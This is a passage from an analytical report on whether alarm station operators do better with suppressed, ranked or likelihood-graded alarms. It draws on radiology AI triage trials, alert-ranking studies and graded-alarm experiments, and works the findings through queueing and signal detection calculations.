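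An intruder's alarm that scores low is still on the list, but the operator may not reach it until the storm has passed, so ranking has in effect suppressed it. If the rate then drops to 40 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another hour and a half. A site that hides alarms at least chooses its threshold and can test it, whereas the effective threshold on a ranked list changes with the weather and the number of staff on duty, without anyone deciding it. However, the operator can see how long the list has become and call for help.

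Computer-security teams often rank alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts so that analysts could start at the top and stop when their time ran out. They tested five rules, such as ranking an alert higher if many different kinds of alert came from the same computer within an hour. Across eight datasets, the best combination of rules ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for ranking by the severity level that comes with each alert.

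These percentages can be converted into waiting times. If 60 harmless alarms are waiting, a real one will on average have 30 of them ahead of it in a random order, 17 at 72 percent and 5 at 92 percent. At 45 seconds each, the operator would reach the real alarm after about 22, 13 and 4 minutes. Some real alarms could wait much longer than these averages, since a filter could rank most intrusions near the top but always put one kind at the bottom.

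Two of the results suggest caution about live alarms. The successful combination used alerts from both before and after the one it was scoring, and a variant that used only earlier alerts averaged 75 percent, barely better than severity level. An alarm station operator has no later alarms when an intruder first touches the fence, although the filter could raise the alarm's rank as more came in. One of the five rules, which ranked rare kinds of alert higher, put nearly every real alert below nearly every false one in one data set, because the attack produced a third of the alerts in that set.

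The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also treats ranking as a way to manage a queue. It notes that some of the main studies tested their methods only in simulation.

### Acknowledge now, classify later

Sandia's interface designers developed a form of ranking without a classifier. In an informal trial, their console's developer was overwhelmed when another engineer set off sensors about once every five seconds. That is 720 alarms an hour, nine times as many as one operator could assess at 45 seconds each.

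Speed describes the proposal that followed, in which one operator looks at each alarm and presses KEEP or DEFER. KEEP passes the alarm to a second operator, who works out what is happening across the site, while DEFER puts it in a queue until there is time to record its type and cause. Every alarm is still acknowledged, as Sandia's customer requires, and eventually classified. If the first operator needed only five seconds to glance at each alarm and choose, the flow of alarms in the trial would be just manageable.

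Under KEEP/DEFER, an operator at least glances at an alarm before deferring it, whereas a classifier may rank an alarm last without anyone having looked at it. But the scheme needs two operators, and a hurried glance can also miss an intruder. Sandia's team had not yet checked the idea against the customer's requirements, and the overload trial had tested the old interface on one person.

The interviews behind the proposal also suggest a drawback to ranking. To tell an attack from bad weather, operators look for a credible path, a series of alarms whose places and times fit someone moving through the site. One of the two former operators ranked the events before and after an alarm third among the things an interface should show. Sorting by score can break up such a series. If an intruder sets off an alarm scored 15 at the outer fence and one scored 70 at the inner fence a minute later, the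 two can appear far apart on the list, with unrelated alarms between them. Speed's design includes a large shared map that colours alarms by how long ago they occurred. Such a map would show the sequence however the list is sorted.

### Is the problem the number of false alerts or their speed?

Hiding alarms raises the share of real ones on the screen and slows the rate at which alarms appear. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues separated these two effects in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. They asked 45 people to sort messages from a scrolling list, modelled on those in a power plant, into four kinds of target alarm and a category for everything else. The participants also compared pairs of rotated shapes in spare moments. Targets made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the messages, and a new message came every one, four or eight seconds. Five people worked under each of the nine combinations.

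The share of targets had no significant effect on how well people detected them, but the message rate did. People did worse with a message every second than with one every four or eight seconds, and performance did not differ between the two slower rates.

If the problem is the pace of alarms, letting operators leave low-scoring alarms waiting gives them much of the relief of suppression without losing any information. Stanton and colleagues similarly argue that process operators seldom have to deal with alarms immediately, and that designers should improve how alarms are presented instead of blocking them. They cite a 1989 study in which an advanced display cut alarms by 80 percent and colour-coded them, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control.

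The experiment provides better evidence that speed is harmful than that false alerts are harmless. With five people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the share of targets. Participants also had to classify every message, which left little room for the cry-wolf effect. The four-second figure doesn't indicate a comfortable rate for an alarm station, because sorting a line of text takes far less time than judging a video.

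### What happened to the cases that scored low

Hospitals have the most experience with lists ordered by AI. A classifier reads each new scan and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review of such tools, cites one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. The most important cases for judging ranking are sick patients whom the classifier scores low, but few studies follow them. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, for instance, compared the AI's positive findings with specialists' reports but did not re-examine the 2,018 scans the AI had marked negative.

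In Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, in an order set by AI. In the first round, urgency made no significant difference to how soon a film was reported. In the second, the median critical film was reported 19 minutes into the session and the median normal film 64 minutes in. The AI itself had sorted the films into these classes, so a critical film that it mistook for normal would count as normal. The second round also introduced a tool that drafted reports, so the large amount of time saved overall does not measure the effect of ranking alone. Sridharan and colleagues warn that low-ranked films might wait longer in a department with fewer radiologists.

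The best evidence on misses comes from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts that switched AI ranking on or off by the day for 93,326 X-rays. Ranking cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a follow-up scan or a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, probably because the hospitals had limited capacity to arrange tests. An alarm station can call guards as soon as an operator has assessed an alarm, so time saved in its queue is more likely to speed up the response.

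Of the 558 people later diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the AI had scored as normal. Radiologists reported an abnormality in 22 of those 55 (40 percent) and in 450 of the 503 that the AI had scored as abnormal (89 percent). The median time to diagnosis was 50 days when only the radiologist had reported an abnormality and 38 days when the AI had also scored the X-ray as abnormal, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 177 days for the 33 people whose X-rays both had classed as normal.

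These figures combine days with and without ranking, so they don't show how much harm a low position did. Radiologists could see the AI's findings on all days, and either those findings or the faintness of the disease could explain why they overlooked so many of the same cancers. But radiologists read all 55 of these X-rays and passed more than half as normal, which weakens the assurance that a low-ranked case is safe once someone reaches it.

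Such cases may also need more time than others. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study in which radiologists' median reading time was about a minute longer for brain haemorrhages that the AI had missed. An operator hurrying through a backlog of low-scoring alarms would find it hard to give them extra time.

A faint sign on a medical scan often means a mild case. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 10 of the 11 haemorrhages that the AI missed were of the mildest grade. A nuclear site lacks this reassurance, because a faint signal at its fence may come from someone crawling slowly to avoid notice, who could be the most dangerous intruder.

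A classifier can also miss an urgent case because it wasn't built to find that kind. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a list of scans on which AI flagged blocked arteries in the brain but could not flag a type of bleeding. Patients with blockages gained most when the threshold for flagging a blockage was low enough that about 20 percent of the healthy scans were also flagged, but patients with bleeding then waited up to 15 minutes longer. At still lower thresholds, the benefit shrank and the delay for bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. An intrusion unlike any in a classifier's training data would likewise rank below every false alert that resembles a more familiar threat.

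### Raising an alarm's rank as it waits

The usual remedy is to rank by waiting time as well as score. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) tested a simple version in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulating about a million X-rays based on the workload of a university hospital. Any X-ray that had waited beyond a set limit moved to the front of the queue.

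| Collapsed lung, minutes to report | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 |
| AI ranking, 18% of cases missed | 36 | 1,178 |
| AI ranking, 5% of cases missed | 37 | 1,293 |
| AI ranking, 18% missed, with a limit on waiting | 39 | 979 |
| Perfect classifier | 30 | 320 |

Ranking more than halved the average time but lengthened the longest, because the films that the AI missed went to the end of the list. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer cases did not help, probably because the extra false alerts filled the top of the list. The limit on waiting removed most of the increase in the longest time and raised the average only slightly. In Baltruschat and colleagues' figures, the longest time was still higher than with reading in order of arrival for all eight findings, although they conclude that the limit solves the problem. For lung congestion, the longest time was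 1,357 minutes with the limit and 916 without ranking.

A limit on waiting time works less well when most of the list exceeds it. At 76 alarms an hour, low-scoring alarms wait more than eight minutes on average. With a limit of two minutes, a large share of them would move to the front, and the high-scoring alarms would wait behind them.

In a gentler version, every alarm gains priority as it waits, and high-scoring alarms gain it faster. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) gives Leonard Kleinrock's 1960s formula for the resulting waits. If high-scoring alarms gain priority four times as fast as the rest, the example changes as follows.

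| Alarms an hour | High-scoring, fixed rank | High-scoring, rising rank | Low-scoring, fixed rank | Low-scoring, rising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 seconds | 33 seconds | 78 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 76 | 25 seconds | 137 seconds | 494 seconds | 477 seconds |

At 76 alarms an hour, rising ranks make high-scoring alarms wait an average of 112 seconds longer and low-scoring alarms 17 seconds less. The gain is so much smaller because the time taken from a few high-scoring alarms is shared among many low-scoring ones. Rising ranks may help the low-scoring alarms that wait longest more than these averages suggest, but they delay high-scoring alarms considerably in a busy hour.

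Oz and colleagues prove that as the load approaches capacity, rising ranks make waits grow without limit for all classes, including the most urgent, whereas fixed ranks confine the growth to the lowest class. They recommend that hospitals under heavy load let ranks rise only among the upper classes and keep the lowest class permanently behind. That is reasonable when a nurse has examined the patients in the lowest class and found them the least urgent. But when a filter orders the list, nobody has examined the alarms in the lowest class, which include the filter's misses.

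Adding staff shortens the wait for every class of alarm. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that ranking saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, and Sandia's queueing model implies the same for alarm stations. With a second operator, alarms arriving at 76 an hour and handled in order of arrival would wait about seven seconds on average, and ranking could hardly improve on that. But two operators can assess at most 160 alarms an hour, so a storm that sets off several hundred would again leave the low-scoring ones unopened.

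## The case for showing every alarm with its likelihood

In a busy hour, an alarm's rank in a list largely determines whether anyone looks at it. A graded display instead shows each alarm with its likelihood, so the operator chooses which to open and can overrule a low score when the alarm's location or timing warrants it.

### The 1988 proposal

Automated monitors often compute how likely a dangerous event is, then reduce the result to alarm or silence. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the idea of including the likelihood in the alert. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitor helped them judge the numbers, using four alert levels that ranged from no alert to an urgent one and were presented as either colours or synthetic speech.

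According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the graded alert made no difference to tracking, but when tracking was hard it helped people do better on the task that the alerts supported. The lack of effect on tracking matters because the extra labels could have drawn attention away from it. But only four people took part, too few to predict how most operators would respond. Sorkin and colleagues also warned that graded alerts might make people respond less often, according to Bustamante and Bliss (2005) in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*.

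### Several thresholds in place of one

A graded display can use the same detector as a binary alarm. The designer keeps the first threshold low, so that few real events fall below it, and adds one or more thresholds above it. The thresholds divide the detector's output into bands, which researchers call stages, each with its own positive predictive value. For example, applying both the liberal and the conservative threshold to the 100 cases used earlier to compare them divides the cases into three stages.

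| Stage | Real events | Harmless events | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Between the thresholds | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Below both thresholds | 1 | 72 | 1% |

With the liberal threshold alone, the operator would receive 27 identical alerts, a third of them real. The second threshold separates 17 alerts that deserve a prompt look from 10 that are seldom real. It adds no misses, because every event that crosses the liberal threshold still produces an alert.

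In most of the experiments on graded alerts, the lowest stage is silence or a message such as "OK". At an alarm station, a sensor has already responded, so the lowest stage is an alarm on the screen marked "unlikely". The one real event in the bottom row is a filter miss. Few experiments measured how people respond to a visible alarm with the lowest label, so the best evidence often concerns the stage above it.

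### Information lost in a binary output

Any yes-or-no output discards the filter's score, as DMA's contact switch does. Signal detection theory gives the size of the loss for an ideal operator whose own evidence, such as the video picture, is independent of the filter's. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the two formulas needed:

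combined d' with the full score = √(d'_H² + d'_A²)

best combined d' with a binary cue ≈ √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d'_H × d'_A)

Here d'_H is the operator's sensitivity and d'_A is the filter's. The first formula dates from the 1960s. Meyer and Kuchar obtained the second by computing the best possible result for many pairs of sensitivities and fitting a curve to the results. If the operator has a d' of 1.7 and the filter 1.5, the full score allows a combined d' of about 2.27, and a binary cue allows about 2.09.

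A display with a few stages falls between these two figures. Two stages divided at the best threshold keep about 64 percent of the information that scores carry about a faint signal, three keep about 81 percent, and four about 88 percent. Multiplying the filter's squared d' by these proportions gives a combined d' of about 2.21 for four stages and 2.08 for two. The two-stage value is close to Meyer and Kuchar's figure.

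To see what this means for intrusions, suppose the operator's final answers include 10 percent of harmless events.

| What the operator gets from the filter | Combined d' | Real events answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 | 66% |
| Only the alarms above one threshold | 1.98 | 76% |
| Every alarm, with one of two labels | 2.09 | 79% |
| Every alarm, with one of four labels | 2.21 | 82% |
| Every alarm, with its full score | 2.27 | 84% |

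The second row represents suppression, with the best possible thresholds for the filter and the operator. A real event is then detected only if the filter passes it and the operator judges it to be real.

So the argument from lost information is sound, but the differences are modest. With four labels, the operator answers about three more real events in 100 than with two labels, and six more than with suppression. Adding further labels gains at most two more. The table's figures are also calculated for an operator who has time to look at every alarm shown and combines the evidence perfectly. Meyer and Kuchar point out that a person and an aid often receive related information, which reduces the benefit of combining them. For example, if a filter scores the same video the operator watches, fog would mislead both.

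### When people look at every case anyway

A finer scale helps operators only if they use it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Before each image, an aid that was right 93 percent of the time displayed its answer. In the first experiment, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, with new participants, it showed only the colour. The aid raised people's d' by 0.48 with the number and by 0.55 without it. A third experiment restored the number and awarded points for accuracy, and d' rose by 0.58.

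According to Bartlett and McCarley's models, ideal use of the number would have added about 0.3 to the best result possible with the colour alone. The 95 percent interval for the number's effect ran from 0.41 worse to 0.27 better, so their comparison could not rule out most of that benefit. The stronger evidence against a benefit is how poorly people used the aid in general. In all three experiments they fell about 0.7 short of the best result possible with yes-or-no advice, and on average they did worse than if they had copied the aid. People who make such incomplete use of yes-or-no advice are unlikely to make good use of more detailed advice.

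The number may have been part of the problem, because participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct. Bartlett and McCarley therefore tried other formats in three more experiments, reported in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019). They presented the strength of evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and then in words, with or without a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and well below the ideal.

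*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) also found little difference between graded and binary aids. In the study, 115 students searched images of simulated cells for an abnormal one. Some had no aid, some had a binary aid, and the rest had one of three graded aids that gave a neutral answer on 18, 36 or 53 percent of cases. The aids helped, and the graded ones did slightly better than the binary one, but that difference could be due to chance. Moving the graded aids' thresholds further apart made their definite answers more reliable but left more cases without one, and it had no clear effect on how well the students searched.

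A more accurate filter might not solve this. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied an aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 people. Performance with the aid fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not compare kinds of label, but their result suggests that operators may waste much of a good filter's advice when they need it most.

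These experiments showed participants every image in turn and gave them no other task. They tested whether a label improves the judgement of a case already in view. An operator with a dozen alarms waiting has to decide which to open first, and a label could help with that choice even if it adds nothing once the operator is watching the video.

### Matching effort to likelihood

Bustamante and Bliss designed their experiment so that checking an alarm took effort. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed simulated resources on one screen, while alarms about two engines appeared on a second screen at a right angle to the first. To check an alarm, a student had to turn away from the main tasks and press a key to see the oil temperature and pressure.

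Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them real. In one session all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, 16 were red with the word "DANGER", and 14 of those were real. The other 84 were yellow with the word "WARNING", and four of those were real.

The students checked 80 percent of the real alarms and 27 percent of the false ones when the alarms were graded, compared with 56 percent and 54 percent when the alarms were identical. The advantage for real alarms was larger when the other tasks were demanding. *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (Bustamante, 2005) appears to describe the same experiment and adds that the students monitored the engines better with the graded alarms.

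The students could not tell a real yellow alarm from a false one before checking it, so they would have checked both at the same rate. On that assumption, the published averages imply that they checked about 96 percent of red alarms and 25 percent of yellow ones.

| Real problems checked, per session | Identical alarms | Graded alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 that scored high | About 8 | About 13 |
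| The 4 that scored low | About 2 | About 1 |

Grading therefore gained five or six high-scoring problems and lost about one low-scoring problem. The total improved a great deal, but the problems the system had underrated were found less often than with no labels. At an alarm station, those would be the filter misses. Hiding the yellow alarms would have lost all four of the underrated problems.

The scoring encouraged students to skip the yellow alarms. They lost three points for ignoring a real alarm and gained three for checking and fixing one. Ignoring a false alarm earned one point, while checking and correctly dismissing it earned a net zero. Under these rules, checking an alarm gives a higher expected score only if the alarm has more than a one in seven chance of being real. To maximize their scores, students should have checked every alarm in the binary session, where 18 percent were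 real, and skipped the yellow alarms in the graded session, since only 5 percent of those were real.

A nuclear site would weigh the outcomes very differently. If missing an intrusion is a thousand times as bad as a wasted look, the operator should open any alarm with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being real. Most alarms labelled "unlikely" might exceed that threshold. The label would then be a reason to open them later or more briefly, but not to skip them. Bustamante and Bliss did not give their students these options.

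*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) found a similar mixture of gain and neglect. In a simulated nuclear control room, 60 students regulated water levels, flow and temperature while watching for two kinds of fault. Half of the two-state system's alarms were real. The three-state system split its alerts into "Alarm", 90 percent of which were real, and "Warning", 10 percent of which were.

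Students scored 0.92 with three-state alarms and 0.47 with two-state alarms at choosing which alarms to answer for the first fault, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference follows almost directly from the design, since students couldn't tell real two-state alarms from false ones until they answered them. Their diagnoses after looking at the plant's indicators are a fairer test. For the first fault, they scored 0.97 with three states and 0.92 with two. For the second, whose indicators were sometimes misleading, they scored 0.76 with three states and 0.66 with two.

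However, the students tended not to answer "Warning", so they looked at the indicators less often. Ragsdale and colleagues concede that two-state alarms were better for diagnosis in some of these cases, because students checked the indicators when they could not dismiss an alarm by its label.

### Why some graded alerts saved no effort

Wickens and Colcombe got the opposite result with their cockpit alerts, even though their pilots also had a second task. The three-level alert did not help pilots detect conflicts better overall in either of their two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. In the first, the pilots' tracking was about 7 percent worse with three levels than with two. In the second, three levels made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult. Colcombe's dissertation covers four experiments, some with a memory task, and also reports that graded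 alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

How often the middle-stage alerts were real may explain much of the difference. In the first cockpit experiment, 81 percent of red alerts and 48 percent of amber ones marked a real conflict, as did 28 percent of cases with no alert. An amber alert therefore meant that the odds were about even and the case was hard to judge, so pilots had as much reason to look as before and one more signal to interpret. Bustamante and Bliss's yellow alarms were real only one time in 20, so students could save a lot of effort by ignoring most of them. This explanation comes from comparing two quite different experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it by changing only the middle stage.

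Aids with more stages also take longer to use. In an early experiment on telling friend from foe with aids of four, six and eight stages, response times followed Hick's law, which says that the time to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount of time, but less information than the last. In the earlier example, going from four stages to eight would raise the combined d' only from 2.21 to about 2.25.

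Labels can help people search as well as judge. St. John and Manes (2002) tested an aid that graded possible target locations on a five-level scale, and Wickens and Colcombe report that it made searches more accurate. According to Swanson, however, the aid helped only when it was reliable, and the grades complicated the path people took through the display. An operator who jumps between coloured alarms on a site map could have the same difficulty.

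### Trust after a false warning

Supporters of graded displays also expect them to weaken the cry-wolf effect. A binary system that raises an alarm over a deer has made a mistake, but a graded system that marks the deer "possible" has not, if one in ten such alarms turns out to be real. Operators should therefore lose less confidence in the graded system and, in particular, keep believing its highest label.

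The students' responses to red alarms fit this expectation. In the binary session, 82 percent of alarms were false and students checked about half of the alarms. The graded session had just as many false alarms, but 80 of the 82 were yellow, and students checked nearly every red alarm. However, the experimenters had told them how reliable each colour was, and the session lasted only half an hour, so the result is better evidence that people act on stated odds than that their trust lasts with experience.

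Swanson describes a 2009 experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante in which a three-level alert led to better decisions when the system was prone to false alerts, but not when it was prone to misses, because people then relied on it less. This supports keeping the first threshold low. Wickens and Colcombe's results fit less well, because lowering the threshold slowed pilots' responses to conflicts only when they had the graded alert, although the evidence for that difference was borderline. Ragsdale and colleagues state in their abstract that participants trusted three-state alarms more, but their results contain no measure of trust.

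Even if the argument holds for the highest label, false alarms still appear under the lower labels, and operators learn from experience that those alarms are almost always harmless. A real intrusion that the classifier scores low will appear under one of the same labels. Operators may keep responding to real alarms that score high partly because they have learned to disregard alarms that score low. At a site where intrusions are extremely rare, even the highest label would mark mostly harmless events, so operators could stop trusting it too.

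### Graded, binary and hidden results in baggage screening

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested displays much like those an alarm station could use. Graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with 30 such items in every 100 images. In one version, a simulated AI aid marked each image "Danger" or "Safe". In the second, it could also choose "Warning" or "Possible safe". In the third, it hid the images it judged safe, and students rechecked only the rest. Each student used all three versions, at a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 percent.

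At 70 and 80 percent reliability, the students' results with two and four labels were too close to tell apart. At 90 percent, they did clearly better with two. With four labels their d' averaged 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56 and close to the 2 or so that Zhou estimates for people working unaided. The students could have reached 2.56 by treating "Danger" and "Warning" as yes and the other two labels as no, so the extra labels seem to have led them to overrule good advice.

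| Label at 90% reliability | Images, of 100 | With a forbidden item | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| Warning | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Safe | 57 | 1 | 2% |

The wording of the labels may have contributed. More than one in five images marked "Possible safe" contained a forbidden item, which is not far below the average for all images. A student who found the phrase reassuring would have missed items that a plain percentage might have prompted them to look for. The middle labels also went to the images hardest to search, just as the amber alerts had gone to the hardest flight paths.

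Zhou concludes that designers should prefer graded labels for less reliable aids, and binary labels or hiding for very reliable ones, but the evidence is too limited to support a general rule. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, and Bartlett and McCarley's larger groups, with an aid of similar reliability, showed no such harm from graded advice. The preference for graded labels at low reliability rests mainly on ratings and interviews, because the students' sensitivity did not differ significantly at that level.

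Students with the 70 percent aid called hiding unacceptable and wanted to check the "safe" images themselves. That aid would have hidden nine forbidden items in every 100 images. Students with the 90 percent aid rated hiding highest of the three designs on every measure of trust, though only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. Their aid would still have hidden three forbidden items in every 100 images. Zhou did not compare detection with and without hiding, because hiding part of the images changes the task. The ratings therefore show that people can be comfortable with hiding, but not that they would miss fewer forbidden items.

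### A console that grades patterns of alarms

Sandia National Laboratories has patented a method that shows the alarm station operator every alarm but grades only some of them. *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness*, filed in October 2019, describes in its summary software that receives the place and time of each alarm and displays the alarms to the operator. The software then looks for relationships among them in space and time. If a group forms a recognisable pattern, it identifies those alarms as genuine and assigns them a level of threat confidence. It can also project where the threat is likely to go next, so that the operator can direct the response force to the right place.

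This automates the search for a credible path that former operators described to Speed, so a faint alarm can count for more because of the alarms around it. Because the alarms are already on the screen, they can all stay in view even if the pattern recognition fails.

However, the confidence level applies only to alarms the software has already judged genuine. The patent summary mentions no level for the rest, so an operator would see some alarms with a confidence level and some without. An intruder's first alarm would normally have none, because a single alarm has no path. It could get one when a later sensor responds, but by then the intruder would be further in. If the intruder set off no other sensor, the alarm would remain among those caused by wind and animals, with no confidence level, and the operator would have to pick it out from the video.

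## Whether graded alarms or fewer alarms leave fewer real events unanswered

An alarm marked "unlikely" stays on the screen, but a real event still goes unanswered if the operator ignores the alarm. Suppressing the alarm removes any chance that the operator will act on it, but operators may then act on more of the alarms that remain. Two experiments at Technische Universität Berlin tested this trade-off by counting joint misses, the real events that people and alarm systems together left unanswered.

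### Grading the same 68 alerts

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run part of a simulated chemical plant. In one corner of the screen, the students worked out how much of a chemical to order by subtracting one three-digit number from another. In the opposite corner, about six containers a minute passed an automatic quality check. For each container, the students had five seconds to click a repair button or let it pass, and the alert was their only information about it.

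Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and the check had a d' of 1.7. All three versions of the alarm system used the same liberal first threshold, which flagged 68 containers. The binary version showed all 68 in red. The three-stage version showed the 16 most suspicious in red and the other 52 in yellow. The four-stage version split those 52 into 18 amber alerts, which meant the product's molecular weight was "probably too high", and 34 yellow ones, which meant it was "potentially too high".

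Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after every mistake, and then learned what share of each colour was actually faulty. In the main session, students earned 1.5 points for a correct order and lost two for a needless repair or a missed fault.

| System | Colour | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts answered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
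| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with the binary system answered 56 percent of its alarms. Those with graded systems answered somewhat fewer alerts in total. Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, which they regard as the more important error for safety. The groups did equally well at ordering chemicals.

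The averages allow a rough estimate of how many faults went unanswered. Students couldn't tell a faulty container from a sound one of the same colour, so about 43 percent of the red alarms they answered in the binary group should have been real, and the same reasoning applies to the other colours. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about 14 unanswered faults with the binary system, 13 with three stages and 10 with four. Four stages may therefore have reduced misses by an amount too small to detect in groups of about 15.

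Grading helps less when people already answer most of the alarms, and an earlier experiment with the same simulation suggests that three stages can even slightly reduce the number of real faults answered. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, people answered about 70 percent of binary alarms, compared with 99 percent of red alerts and 31 percent of warnings from a three-stage system. If the alerts divided between the colours as they did in 2014, people answered about 20 of 30 real faults with the binary system and 18 or 19 with the graded one.

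### A stricter alarm that everyone obeyed

The students who used the four-stage alarm behaved almost as if it had only two stages. They answered most red and amber alerts and treated yellow much like green, which meant a container was sound. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber might work just as well.

*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this idea with 60 students in a very similar set-up. One group had the liberal binary alarm, another had a three-stage alarm and another had a four-stage alarm. The remaining group had a conservative binary alarm, which turned red only for cases that the four-stage system would have marked red or amber. About 69 percent of the conservative system's alarms were real, compared with 43 percent for the liberal one.

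The conservative alarm stayed silent on about seven of the 30 faults, compared with about one for the liberal alarm and for each graded system. Yet the students who used it left significantly fewer faults unanswered than any other group. They all answered the alarms and did nothing when the system was silent, so they all made exactly the same number of errors of each kind. Their joint sensitivity, the d' of student and system together, was also the highest of the four groups.

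In the four-stage group, 10 of 14 students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, which had much the same effect as hiding them. At least half the group answered nearly every amber warning. The four-stage alarm gave a higher joint sensitivity than the liberal binary alarm, but not significantly fewer misses. The three-stage alarm was not significantly better than the liberal binary alarm on either measure, perhaps because about half of the real faults triggered yellow warnings, and students answered only some of those.

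### Why the stricter alarm won

The counts in the next table combine the response rates from 2014 with the thresholds used in 2019, on the assumption that everyone obeys the conservative alarm. Neither paper contains these counts.

| System | Real events flagged, of 30 | Real events answered | Joint misses | Needless responses | Joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | 29 | 16 | 14 | 22 | 0.6 |
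| Three-stage | 29 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Conservative binary | 23 | 23 | 7 | 11 | 1.7 |

All four systems used a detector with a d' of 1.7, so the last column shows how much of that sensitivity was left after the students had decided. With the liberal binary alarm, most of it was lost. The students left 30 of the 68 alarms unanswered, and because the alarms looked identical, they couldn't tell which were more likely to be real. About 13 of those 30 were. The conservative threshold removed more alarms, 34, but these had the lowest scores, and only about six were real.

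If operators will ignore some alarms anyway, letting a filter choose which ones is better than letting operators choose at random. In the Berlin example, the liberal system flags 29 real events. Hiding the lower 34 alarms leaves fewer joint misses whenever operators would otherwise answer fewer than 23 of those events (79 percent). The students answered 56 percent in 2014 and about 70 percent in the earlier experiment, so hiding would have left fewer joint misses both times.

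The earlier condition for suppression to pay can be restated for two thresholds on the same sensors. The conservative one leaves fewer joint misses if:

c_L / c_C < H_C / H_L

Here H_L and H_C are the shares of real events that the liberal and conservative thresholds flag, and c_L and c_C are the shares of those flagged events that operators answer. If operators answer every conservative alarm, c_C is 1 and the break-even compliance rate is H_C / H_L. The base rate cancels out because both thresholds are applied to the same real events, but it still affects people's willingness to answer.

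The break-even rate also depends on how well the filter separates real events from harmless ones, measured by d'. The next table varies only d' and keeps the Berlin systems' false-alert rates, 56 percent of harmless events for the liberal threshold and 16 percent for the conservative one.

| Filter's d' | Real events flagged, liberal | Real events flagged, conservative | Break-even compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
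| 1.0 | 87% | 50% | 57% |
| 1.7 | 97% | 77% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 99.6% | 93% | 94% |

With the best of these filters, hiding alarms leaves fewer real events unanswered unless operators would answer at least 94 percent of the real events flagged by the liberal threshold. With the worst, the two thresholds would be almost equal if operators answered the liberal threshold's alarms at the 56 percent rate seen in 2014. It is also harder to expect operators to answer every alarm from a poor filter, since only 58 percent of the worst filter's conservative alarms would be real at the Berlin base rate. If operators answered 80 percent of those alarms, the break-even rate would fall to 46 percent, and the liberal threshold would leave fewer real events unanswered.

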